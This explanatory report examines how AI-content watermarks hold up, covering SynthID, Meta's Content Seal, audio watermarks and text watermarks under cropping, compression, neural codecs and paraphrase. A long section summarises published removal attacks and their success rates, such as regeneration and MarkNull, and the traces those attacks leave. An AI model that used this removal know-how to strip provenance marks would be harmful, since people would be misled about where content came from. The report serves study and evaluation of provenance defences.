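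| Type of edit | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything (Meta) | Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100% | 84% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Added noise | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality loss, such as compression | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 100% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 15–16% |
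| Several edits combined | 98% | 56% | 31% | 21–22% | 27–28% |
| All 30 edits | 99.7% | 83% | 77% | 69% | 67% |

All five watermarks handled compression well, so a company's claim that its watermark survives compression does little to set it apart. The watermarks differed much more under spatial changes and combined edits. Colour filters also caused problems for some methods, with Watermark Anything dropping to 84% and an earlier version of Video Seal (not in the table) to 66%.

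The row for combined edits is the most relevant to sharing, because a reposted picture has often been resized, compressed and cropped. Milder combinations, in which DeepMind chose the strength of each edit at random, did less damage. Watermark Anything survived 96% of them and Video Seal 1.0 about 85%, but StegaStamp still survived only half.

These results probably make SynthID-O look somewhat better than it would in an outside test. DeepMind chose the edits and their strengths, and SynthID-O's training very likely included most of them. The rival watermarks ran at their default settings, and their developers had designed them for different lists of edits. The test therefore shows that a watermark can survive a long list of edits its developers prepared for, but it is weaker evidence about edits they didn't expect.

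DeepMind's tables also combine cropping with other spatial changes, so they don't show what happens to SynthID-O when someone keeps only a third of a picture. Two outside tests of Meta's watermark addressed a similar question.

### Content Seal and the cropping tests

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on July 7, 2026. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta promised that Content Seal's hidden signal "stays intact" when someone crops, compresses, resizes or screenshots the picture. Meta also previewed a detection tool and said on the tool's website that it could identify cropped images.

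Reuters tested that promise the same week. According to its story, which GDN Online republished, Meta's tool verified all 40 original Muse Image pictures but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their size.

Meta's launch announcement had set no limit on how much of the picture a user could crop, but the company replied that heavy cropping might remove the signal.

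An everyday change of format can remove as much of a picture as the heavier crops in the Reuters test, if Reuters measured size by area. Cropping a widescreen 16:9 picture to a vertical 9:16 one for a phone screen, at full height, leaves 32% of the original area. Cropping it to a square leaves 56%.

AI or Not, a company that sells a competing detector, found a similar problem in a larger test. Meta's tool recognised 101 of 103 untouched Meta AI images but only 36 of 102 cropped ones (35%). AI or Not has a commercial reason to publish this result, and it doesn't report how tightly it cropped the images. Still, the difference between its 35% and the 45% in the Reuters test is small enough to be due to chance.

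The type of picture mattered a lot. Meta's tool recognised 31 of 50 cropped portraits, food pictures and objects, but only 5 of 52 cropped landscapes and scenes, a difference far too large to be chance. Landscapes often contain smooth areas such as sky, which have little texture to hide a watermark in, so a crop may keep the parts where the signal was weakest. AI or Not may also have cropped the landscapes more tightly. Whatever the cause, a single survival rate for cropping could be very misleading for a particular picture.

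Neither test measured a false positive rate. Meta may have set a strict threshold to avoid false accusations, in which case some of the missed crops still contain a weak signal that a looser threshold would detect. AI or Not claims its own detector caught 98% of the cropped images, but it tested only AI-generated pictures, so the test didn't measure how many real photos the detector would flag.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from zero. That is a fair defence of watermarking in general. Content Seal reached 90% on untouched images in both tests, but fell to half that rate or less on cropped ones.

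### Screenshots and photos of a screen

A screenshot usually combines mild edits, mainly resizing and overlays. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* lists surviving screenshots as one advantage of watermarks over metadata, and OpenAI uses both for that reason. The claim is plausible, because the good watermarks in DeepMind's tests handled overlays and loss of quality almost perfectly. But DeepMind's tables have no separate figure for screenshots, and Meta gave no survival rate with its own claim about them.

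Photographing a screen does more damage to a watermark. The camera captures the picture at an angle, under the room's lighting and through the display's pixel grid, and the phone then processes and compresses the photo. Each of these alters the watermark, and several also shift its position.

EBU Spotlight (2026) observed that SynthID's detector missed a Google-made image photographed from a screen, which fits this pattern. This is a single observation with no count of attempts, so it shows that SynthID can fail this way but not how often. StegaStamp shows that a watermark can survive being photographed, at least if some loss of image quality is acceptable. Google would have to decide whether people photograph screens often enough to justify giving SynthID a more visible pattern or a shorter message.

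### Video

Video watermarks have one advantage over image watermarks because an encoder can put the same message in every frame, which lets the decoder combine many damaged readings. Suppose compression flips each bit in 20% of frames. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 frames would get each bit wrong only about 0.04% of the time. The true benefit is smaller because the errors are not independent. Video compression copies much of each frame from its neighbours, including the damage.

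Watermarks can also make compressed videos larger. A video codec, the software that compresses video, saves space by storing only what changes between frames, and a watermark adds faint changes that the codec must either store or discard. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) reports that the company's first version raised the data needed for a given picture quality by about 20%, which would have increased viewers' bandwidth use by the same amount.

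Meta reduced the cost by marking only some frames, which its engineers say barely affected how accurately the detector read the message. But it could matter for anyone checking a single frame. EBU Spotlight describes journalists checking screenshots from OpenAI's videos, which are marked with SynthID, because OpenAI's tool did not accept video files. This works only if the chosen frame carries a readable mark, and with a system like Meta's, that frame might never have had one.

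Meta says its video watermarks persist through re-encoding and editing, and the company uses them to detect AI-generated video and to identify who posted a clip first. It published no survival rate or false positive rate. Its engineers do describe problems they ran into, including visible flaws that standard quality scores missed and that they found only by having people inspect the videos. Their account is useful evidence of the difficulties of watermarking at scale, but outsiders can't learn from it how many marked clips are still detectable after two or three uploads.

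In DeepMind's table, the video watermark Video Seal 1.0 was tested on still images, where it survived nearly all compression but only about half of the strongest spatial edits. This is slight, indirect evidence about video, but spatial edits may threaten video watermarks more than re-encoding does, because people who repost videos often crop them to a new shape or place them inside a larger frame.

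### Audio

Audio watermarks hide a pattern in the sound wave or its frequencies. They survive ordinary compression very well. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares Meta's AudioSeal, WavMark and a new method called DeltaMark. The table gives the share of marked clips each detector found, with its false positive rate in brackets.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
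|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (0%) | 100% (0.6%) |
| AAC at 64 kbps | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (1.0%) |
| DAC neural codec, higher quality | 91.0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 99.5% (0.4%) |
| DAC neural codec, lower quality | 55.2% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 96.5% (0.3%) |
| TiCodec neural codec | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 6.9% (0.2%) |

An MP3 at 32 kbps sounds noticeably poor, and music services normally use several times as much data. Watermarks that survive that much compression should also survive a normal MP3.

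MP3 keeps an approximation of the original sound wave, but a neural codec turns the sound into a short series of codes and generates a new wave from them. The codes describe what a listener would notice, so the codec tends to leave out a good watermark, which a listener doesn't notice. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that developers now use these codecs widely, both to compress audio and to generate speech. A recording could therefore lose its watermark without anyone intending to remove it.

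Training a watermark on one neural codec helped it survive a similar codec but hardly helped against a very different one. DeltaMark was trained only on EnCodec, yet it also survived DAC, which is similar. AudioSeal's training also included EnCodec, which may explain why it survived DAC better than WavMark did. But TiCodec, which is very different from EnCodec, defeated all three watermarks almost completely.

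DeltaMark leads the comparison but also produces more false alarms. Its 1.0% false positive rate for AAC would mean 10,000 wrong results in every million unmarked clips. A stricter threshold would reduce these, but DeltaMark would probably then miss more watermarks in clips processed by neural codecs. Its developers also ran the comparison themselves, as DeepMind did with SynthID-O.

Changing the playback speed, which people routinely do to fit a song or a speech into a short video, also causes problems for watermarks. In the tests for *NeuMark* (2026), a watermark designed around neural codecs, speed changes were hard for every method. The decoder relies on each part of the pattern occurring at a certain moment, and speeding up a clip shifts every part.

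Re-recording combines several of these problems. When someone plays a clip through a speaker and records it with a phone, the room adds echo and background noise, the speaker and microphone change the balance of frequencies, and the timing changes slightly. High survival rates under MP3 and AAC compression are therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive re-recording. This is a serious gap because people often capture voice messages and broadcasts this way.

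### SynthID in use

SynthID is the most important of these systems to test because so much content carries it. Gowal and colleagues put the total at more than ten billion images and video frames in October 2025. Google's count passed 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 and reached 180 billion by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These totals count items that were watermarked when they were generated. They don't show how many of the copies now online still have a watermark that a detector can read.

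Google's public portal covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that support for Apple is coming soon. For video and audio, the portal marks which segments contain the watermark, which should help with clips that mix real and generated material.

Google's advice to the portal's users is more cautious than its published test results. Rijo reports that Google's FAQ page tells users that heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate, so they should upload the highest-quality copy they can find. Google also warns there that the tool can, very rarely, report a watermark in a file that never had one, and that no signal is completely robust.

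Nearly everything known about SynthID's survival rate comes from Google. The 99.7% result is for SynthID-O on still images, and the watermark on Google's own pictures may do better or worse. Gowal and colleagues expect their lessons about deployment to apply also to audio, but they tested only images. The portal's documentation includes no survival rates for video or audio either. The clearest evidence on ordinary handling from outside Google is EBU Spotlight's photo of a screen, a single failure that can't establish a survival rate.

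The portal makes a proper outside test possible. To show with 95% confidence that SynthID survives a particular crop at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 marked pictures and no misses. Confirming a false positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unmarked files and no false alarms. Because Google limits daily use and bans automated checking, these tests would take a single newsroom a long time. Google could speed this up by giving independent researchers a higher limit, or by publishing survival rates for each type of edit on the version of SynthID that its products use.

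## Can someone who sets out to remove a media watermark succeed?

Someone with some technical skill can usually remove a watermark if they accept slightly lower image quality. Researchers have removed most of the published image watermarks they attacked, often using only the marked picture. In a 2026 test, eight attacks each erased Google's SynthID from all 20 pictures. However, removal often leaves traces that a forensic test can detect.

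### What the attacker has

Many attackers have only the watermarked picture. They don't know which watermark it carries and can't check whether an attempt has worked, so they need changes that damage watermarks in general.

Some attackers can also query a detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) distinguishes between submitting a batch of pictures prepared in advance and choosing each picture based on earlier answers. Rate limits slow the second kind of attack more, because the attacker has to wait for each answer, while a batch can be spread across many accounts. Rate limits don't stop someone who has a leaked or reverse-engineered copy of the detector.

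Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) point out in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* that many schemes put the same pattern in every picture. An attacker who has many marked and unmarked pictures can then expose the pattern by comparing them, because the differences in content average out.

The best-equipped attackers have the watermarking model's encoder, its decoder or both. Anyone can download these for many research watermarks, but Google keeps SynthID's private. Secrecy may help less than one would expect, since the attack in *ProxyEraseAgent* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 94.8% of pictures without the target's decoder and 99.7% with it.

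### The main kinds of attack

Regeneration adds noise to the picture to drown out the watermark, then uses a generative model to rebuild it without the noise. The model restores the features pictures normally have, which don't include the watermark.

Attackers use optimisation to calculate small changes that lower a detector's score. Those without access to the detector use a stand-in, such as the decoder of a different watermark.

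An attacker can also try to remove a watermark by adding a second one. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) argues that adding and removing a watermark are almost the same problem, since both require a barely visible change that alters a detector's result. A second encoder often overwrites the details that the first one changed.

In 2024, the WAVES benchmark tested 26 attack variants, and regeneration was among the most effective. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference held a watermark removal challenge the same year, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that the winning system also used regeneration. According to Bulychev and colleagues, attacks in the challenge worked better when the attacker knew which watermark had been used.

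Watermarks have improved since then. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that basic regeneration left more than 90% of the watermark bits readable in three of the stronger open schemes, so newer attacks combine regeneration with optimisation.

### Results from 2026

The table compares the new attacks with two older ones, UnMarker and a random-walk attack. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) ran the older two on a watermark called PRC in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*. The table mostly gives picture quality as LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical.

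| Test | What the attacker had | Watermarks | What survived | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, MarkNull | The picture and an unmarked public model | Nine open schemes | 53% of bits on average in eight schemes (50% is chance); the ninth detected in 43% of pictures | Best average score of nine attacks |
| Cao and colleagues, MarkNull | The same | SynthID | 0 of 20 pictures | LPIPS 0.12 for a milder version |
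| Yao and colleagues | The picture and public decoders for other watermarks | 11 open schemes | 5% of pictures, by a loose standard | LPIPS 0.05 or less |
| Bulychev and colleagues, second watermark | Watermark encoders, and knowledge of which scheme was used | Eight open schemes | Almost nothing in five; at least half of pictures in two | Under half the damage of the strongest regeneration attacks |
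| Goonatilake and Ateniese, UnMarker | The picture | PRC | 0 of 150 pictures | All 150 at LPIPS 0.35 or less |
| Goonatilake and Ateniese, random walk | The picture | PRC | 0 of 150 pictures | 64 of 150 at LPIPS 0.35 or less |

SynthID is the only deployed system in the table. Cao and colleagues made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, ran nine attacks on them and asked Gemini whether it could find the watermark. Eight attacks removed it from every picture, so the true success rate of each of those eight attacks is very probably above 80%. The ninth, a simple form of regeneration, removed it from none, which shows that Gemini could read these watermarks before the stronger attacks. Google may have changed SynthID since Imagen 3, and its public portal may detect weaker signals than Gemini does. Even so, the 99.7% survival rate that DeepMind reported for its partner version under ordinary edits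 is a poor guide to survival under attack.

The milder version of MarkNull typically changed pictures watermarked with SynthID by 14 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. That change might be noticeable next to the original, but people who see only the reposted copy have nothing to compare it with.

The average of 53% for the open schemes makes removal look more complete than it was, because it combines schemes well above 50%, such as VINE at 65%, with others well below it, such as Gaussian Shading at 42%. A score below 50% means that more than half the bits have flipped, so a detector that also looks for the reversed message could recover some of the signal. A score above 50% can also leave a detectable watermark. If a 100-bit watermark kept 65% of its bits and the errors were independent, a detector would still find it in about 70% of pictures at a 1% false positive rate,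 but in fewer than 5% at one in a million. The same attack could therefore defeat a detector used to accuse someone, which needs a very low false positive rate, but not one used to choose posts for review.

Yao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it flipped at least 10% of a watermark's bits, though many watermarks can survive that much damage. Their attack usually flipped more, averaging 37%. They also shrank every picture to 128 × 128 pixels, which leaves little room for a watermark. In their tests, JPEG compression alone succeeded on at least 95% of pictures marked with Video Seal or TrustMark. Versions of both watermarks survived nearly all compression in DeepMind's tests on larger pictures. The 94.8% success rate that Yao and colleagues reported therefore probably overstates how well their attack would work on full-size images.

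Bulychev and colleagues found that adding a second watermark with the same scheme almost completely erased the first one for StegaStamp and for Meta's Pixel Seal and Video Seal. They also trained a classifier that correctly identified a picture's watermarking scheme 88–95% of the time, so an attacker may not need to know the scheme in advance. The method is harder to use against SynthID because outsiders don't have its encoder. Someone could run a picture through a Google tool that adds SynthID, but the result would presumably carry a new SynthID watermark and still be identifiable as AI-generated.

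An attack's success rate can also vary between studies. Cao and colleagues found that UnMarker left 91% of PRC's bits readable, while Goonatilake and Ateniese found that it removed PRC from every picture. UnMarker has lighter and heavier versions, so the two teams may have used it at different strengths.

Studies of watermark removal mostly test open research schemes, partly for ethical reasons. *Hide&Seek* (2026) tests a low-cost attack that rebuilds selected pixels, using only the researchers' own hardware and no commercial services. Some of the open schemes come from companies, whose products may use different versions.

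There is less evidence for video and audio. MarkNull reduced the share of bits read correctly from two open video watermarks to 47% and 50%, which is about chance, but only in clips of 16 small frames. None of these papers tested attacks on audio watermarks, but since a neural codec can erase them by accident, deliberate removal is unlikely to be harder.

### Why regeneration defeats faint watermarks

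*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that regeneration can remove any watermark that changes a picture's pixels only slightly, including future ones.

Suppose the distance between a marked picture and its unmarked original, measured across all the pixels, is at most Δ. The attack converts the marked picture into an internal representation, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each number in it, and rebuilds the picture. If the conversion scales the distance by a factor of L, the marked and unmarked representations are at most LΔ apart.

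After the noise is added, telling the two apart means distinguishing two bell curves of width σ whose centres are at most LΔ apart. Rebuilding the picture can't restore the lost information. For any detector with false positive rate α, even one with the secret key, the survival rate is therefore at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − LΔ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a 1% false positive rate, this limit is 75% when LΔ/σ is 3, 37% when it is 2, and 9% when it is 1. A fainter watermark (a smaller Δ) or more noise (a larger σ) lowers the limit.

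More noise also destroys more of the picture. Zhao and colleagues prove that the rebuilt picture stays close to the original, but how close depends on the amount of noise and on the model that rebuilds it. In their experiments, regeneration removed the RivaGAN watermark from 98% of pictures, with a typical error of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. Removing more robust watermarks takes more noise, which may be why basic regeneration failed against the stronger schemes in Cao and colleagues' tests.

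The proof doesn't cover watermarks that change a picture's composition, because those can move many pixels a long way. Zhao and colleagues suggested such watermarks as an alternative, and one of them, Tree-Ring, withstood their attack. MarkNull has since cut Tree-Ring's detection rate from 100% to 43%. Another 2026 result in the same tests was 0%, but the pictures were severely damaged.

A visible watermark can also change the picture more than an invisible one can. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (Liang, Li and Sun, 2025) presents a method that removes invisible watermarks using only one marked picture. But this method and other attacks that use only the image had limited success against visible watermarks trained to resist removal.

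### The "Watermarks in the Sand" argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a broader argument that also covers watermarks in a picture's composition. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

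- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and repeating them can reach the whole range of good outputs fairly quickly.

A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of the good outputs that a prompt allows. An attacker can exploit this by starting from the marked output, making random changes and keeping only those that don't reduce quality. After enough changes, the result depends very little on the starting point, so it is unlikely to be in the small share the detector flags. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which watermarking scheme was used.

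The first assumption is fairly safe. Judging a picture is usually easier than making one, and Zhang and colleagues expect automated judging to improve along with the generators. The second is harder to verify because the proof assumes that random changes spread quickly through the good outputs and doesn't show how many changes a real picture would need.

The proof also shows only that the attack preserves quality, so the attacker might end up with a different picture that suits the prompt equally well. That is fine for someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood, but not for someone who needs to keep a particular face, pose and background. Zhang and colleagues respond that a very specific prompt also leaves less room for a watermark, and a prompt with only one good output leaves none. Real prompts fall somewhere between that extreme and a completely open request.

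Goonatilake and Ateniese's tests suggest that removing a watermark this way often lowers the picture's quality. Their version of the random-walk attack repainted small patches of each picture 50 times. It removed the watermark from all 150 pictures, but only 64 stayed close enough to the original to meet the quality limit.

Weak watermarks still have uses despite both proofs. Zhang and colleagues say they can make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce, and can be used to trace content that nobody has tried to disguise.

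### Watermarks designed to resist removal

Some newer schemes avoid using the same pattern in every picture. ISTS, a scheme by Zhu and colleagues, chooses the watermark's position and the generation step at which to add it based on what the picture shows. Attacks could defeat earlier detectors by pushing the watermark so far in the opposite direction that marked pictures scored lower than ordinary ones, so ISTS also treats an unusually low score as evidence of a watermark. Its design assumes that the attacker doesn't know how it works, so its reported resistance may not hold against an attack adapted to it.

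Liu and colleagues' key-based scheme verified ownership correctly in an average of 98.4% of cases across 12 attacks in their tests, and in up to 99% under removal attacks. They also report that it withstood attacks tailored to it. MarkNull's developers tested neither this scheme nor ISTS, so it is unknown how either would fare against MarkNull.

Lee and Chang offer a mathematical guarantee for their attack on an earlier defence, which hid the watermark's pattern with a secret transformation shared by all pictures. The defence's proof covered only attackers without a detector. By querying the detector, Lee and Chang recovered almost all of the transformation, after which each later removal would take little work. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, this took about 268 million queries, or 23 hours on five graphics processors running their own copy of the detector. Google's users together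 take about nine months to make that many checks, so the attack would be impractical through a rate-limited public portal but feasible with a leaked detector.

One watermarking scheme uses a fresh transformation for each picture as well as a permanent secret. It comes with a proof that an attacker who submits queries in batches can do essentially no better than someone adding random noise √2 times as strong. The proof applies to changes of limited size in the picture's estimated starting noise. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries or who exploit errors in estimating that starting noise. It also doesn't rule out removal by random noise, which, at the strongest level tested, removed a simple watermark from 8% of pictures and a 512-bit message from 17%.

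### Traces left by removal

Removing a picture's watermark can leave detectable traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate detector for each of six attacks. Each detector identified at least 99% of its attack's outputs, with a false positive rate of about 1%. They also tested five of the attacks on 150 pictures each. Only one of the 750 results had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and was not flagged by the forensic detector.

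These detectors were trained on examples of the attack they were meant to detect, and a new attack could leave different traces. MarkNull wasn't among the six. Its developers built their own test, which caught more than 90% of attacked pictures for one watermark at a low false positive rate. However, MarkNull's faster version was harder to detect consistently.

Ordinary sharing also weakens the traces. JPEG compression cut the share of UnMarker pictures that Goonatilake and Ateniese detected to 70%, at a 1% false positive rate. A platform could probably recover some of the loss by training a detector on compressed copies.

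*RemTraceNet* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of 23 processes and 10 watermark configurations. Its detectors caught 83–88% of processed pictures at a 1% false positive rate. But 12 of the 23 processes were ordinary signal or geometric changes, so a positive result may show only that someone edited the picture.

*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports no obvious, consistent artefacts after a diffusion model removes a watermark. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, since a trained detector can pick up statistical patterns that people miss.

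Attackers may also learn to hide these traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese altered the outputs of one attack so that an existing forensic detector missed 99.97% of them, but a newly trained detector could again tell the altered images from clean ones. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that, under idealised assumptions, an attack could leave no trace, but only by replacing the watermarked detail with detail drawn from exactly the range that clean versions of the same picture would have. Nobody yet knows how to do this with real images.

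The larger practical problem is false accusations. Suppose one in 1,000 pictures on a platform has had its watermark removed, and a forensic detector flags 99% of these but also 1% of the other pictures. In a million pictures, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only 9% of its flags would be right. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend using the detector's scores to screen pictures, not as proof of malicious removal.

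### Using a model that never adds a watermark

Someone who wants an unmarked AI picture may not need to remove a watermark. They can use an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run. Whoever runs the model controls the software around it, so they can skip a watermark that is added as a separate step. A few schemes, such as Stable Signature, build the watermark into the model itself, but people can still use models released without one.

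Image models that add no watermark are already easy to get. MarkNull relies on one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to work out how to change a picture. The same public model can therefore help remove a watermark or produce a picture that never had one.

Making watermarks harder to remove has limited value because deceivers can use models that don't add them. If 70% of deceptive AI pictures came from such models, even an unremovable watermark could identify at most 30% of deceptive AI pictures. The true share is unknown and probably depends on how much better the watermarking models are at producing what the deceiver wants.

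A watermark's resistance to removal matters most when people can't get what they want from a model that doesn't add watermarks. They may need a capability that only a watermarking service offers, or may want to hide the origin of an existing picture, such as one they copied from another person. Resistance also helps against people who use a popular app out of habit and only later think about concealment. A determined group that plans ahead can avoid the watermark from the start by using a model that doesn't add one.

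## Do text watermarks survive editing, paraphrase and translation?

Text watermarks survive copying and pasting, and in long passages they often survive light editing. Paraphrasing or translating usually removes them. OpenAI's detector found the company's new text watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages, but in only 17% after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words. These figures come from *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan [樊], 2026), a China Science Daily interview with the lead author on OpenAI's technical report.

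Unlike signed metadata, a text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives when someone changes the file format, transcribes a screenshot or retypes the text.

### How a secret key can steer a model's words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and the software normally uses a random number to choose between them.

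A watermarking system calculates that random number from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a pseudorandom function. The function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral in December 2026, compares this to generating a series of coin flips from a secret number. Every flip looks fair, but anyone who knows the number can regenerate the series. A fair coin would match 12 of those flips in a row only about once in 4,100 attempts.

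The detector checks a passage by recalculating the pseudorandom numbers from the key and the text, then testing whether the words agree with them more often than they would by chance. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, so it can check a paragraph found on a website.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that sorts the vocabulary before each token is generated. It uses a key and the preceding text to determine which tokens go on a "green" list, then makes those tokens somewhat more likely. The model will often pick a green token when several words would fit, but when only one word makes sense, the increase is usually too small to change the outcome.

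The detector rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and the passage has T tokens, unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The z-score measures how far the actual count G is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text are green by chance, and half are green in marked text. A marked passage of 200 tokens then has about 100 green tokens instead of 50, so z = (100 − 50)/√37.5 ≈ 8.2. This is far above 2.33, the threshold that gives a false positive rate of about 1%. Fewer than one in a trillion unmarked passages of that length would have at least 100 green tokens.

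But raising the probability of green tokens changes how the model writes. Later methods avoid this by leaving the probabilities alone and replacing only the source of randomness.

### Aaronson's Gumbel method

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed such a method at OpenAI in 2022. For each candidate token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1. It then calculates R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, and picks the token with the highest result.

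Say the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key assigns them 0.5 and 0.8. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 for "grey" and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57 for "overcast", so the software writes "overcast". Across all possible keys, it would still choose "overcast" exactly 40% of the time. Researchers call a method with this property distortion-free.

The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for each token in the text. An unmarked token scores 1 on average. Marked tokens tend to have a higher R, so they score more.

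In his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson argues that watermarking need not lower the quality of a model's answers, because the model could have given a huge number of roughly equally good ones and the key only influences which of them the user gets.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of the original method. Once the key is fixed, the same prompt always produces the same answer. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated phrase produces the same pseudorandom numbers, which tend to lead to the same next word.

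### SynthID-Text's tournaments

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, keeps some ordinary randomness in choosing words. It draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities, which can include the same word more than once, and then runs a knockout tournament between them.

Suppose the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "wet". The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each word a separate score of 0 or 1 for each round. In the first round, it compares "grey" with "overcast" and the other "grey" with "wet". The word with the higher first-round score wins each match, and a random draw settles ties. The software then compares the two winners' second-round scores in the same way and writes the word that wins.

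Likely words enter the tournament more often, so each word's chance of being written, averaged over the keys, stays the same. The candidates change from one run to the next, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. Tournament scores average 0.5 in unmarked text, and the detector looks for words with unusually high scores.

### Why short, factual and code-like text carries little signal

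All three methods need the model to have more than one plausible next word. If all four tournament candidates are the same word, that word wins regardless of the key. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at each token. Its effect on the Gumbel method follows from the distribution that Sander and colleagues give for R. If the chosen token had probability 1/n, its average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so a choice between two equally likely words scores 1.5 on average. The table shows how long a text would have to be for its average total score to reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, if every token involved the same kind of choice.

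| Model's probabilities for two possible words | Average score per marked token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.50 | About 27 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.26 | About 95 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.05 | About 2,400 |

The detector would still miss around half of marked texts at these lengths, so reliable detection needs longer passages. Real passages mix predictable and unpredictable word choices, but the calculation shows why a watermark can leave a clear signal in a paragraph of opinion and almost none in a page of algebra.

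Proofreading leaves little watermark signal. If someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words in the result are the person's own, and the few corrections may be too little text for a detector to find the watermark.

Experts disagree about how much watermarking code can carry. Anthropic says code generally carries less because it often has to be exact, though comments leave room for choice. Aaronson replied to a reader of his blog that most code should have plenty of entropy, since programmers can name variables freely and solve the same small problem in several ways. The reader, a programmer, objected that models copy the conventions of existing code and that automatic formatters standardise the spacing. Even if Aaronson is right about freshly generated code, programmers routinely reformat files and rename variables, which would remove part of the signal.

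Better detectors can pick up more of the available signal. Meta's TextSeal uses a smaller model to estimate how much choice there was for each token, then gives tokens with little choice as little as a tenth of the weight of those with the most. *TTMark* (2026) chooses tokens in pairs, since an almost certain word may be followed by a less certain one, and reports that using both choices together improves detection in low-entropy text. Neither approach helps when the model has no choice.

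### One changed word affects several positions

Editing damages the watermark in more than just the changed words. The detector calculates the pseudorandom number for each token from the tokens before it, so if one token changes, the detector also calculates the wrong number for the next, even if that next token is unchanged.

Replacing a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token passage at random lowers its z-score from 8.2 to 4.6 if each green list depends on one preceding token. A position then keeps its signal only when both its own token and the one before it are unchanged. The chance of this is 0.75², or 56%, and the edited passage has about 78 green tokens.

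If each list depends on the four preceding tokens, a position keeps its signal only when five tokens in a row are unchanged. That is true of 0.75⁵, or 24%, of positions, so the average z falls to 1.9, below the 2.33 needed for a 1% false positive rate. Scores vary between passages, so a detector would still catch about a third of them.

| Change to the 200-token passage | z if lists depend on one preceding token | z if they depend on four |
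|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 25% replaced at random | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 25% replaced in one continuous block | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% replaced at random | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Whether a text watermark survives editing depends as much on where the edits fall as on how many there are. Rewriting the final paragraph of an essay leaves the watermark intact in the rest of the text, but replacing every fourth word with a synonym nearly destroys it.

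A watermark in a long report can survive editing that would make it undetectable in a single paragraph, because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Under the four-token design, an 800-token text with a quarter of its tokens replaced at random would still have a z-score of 3.9.

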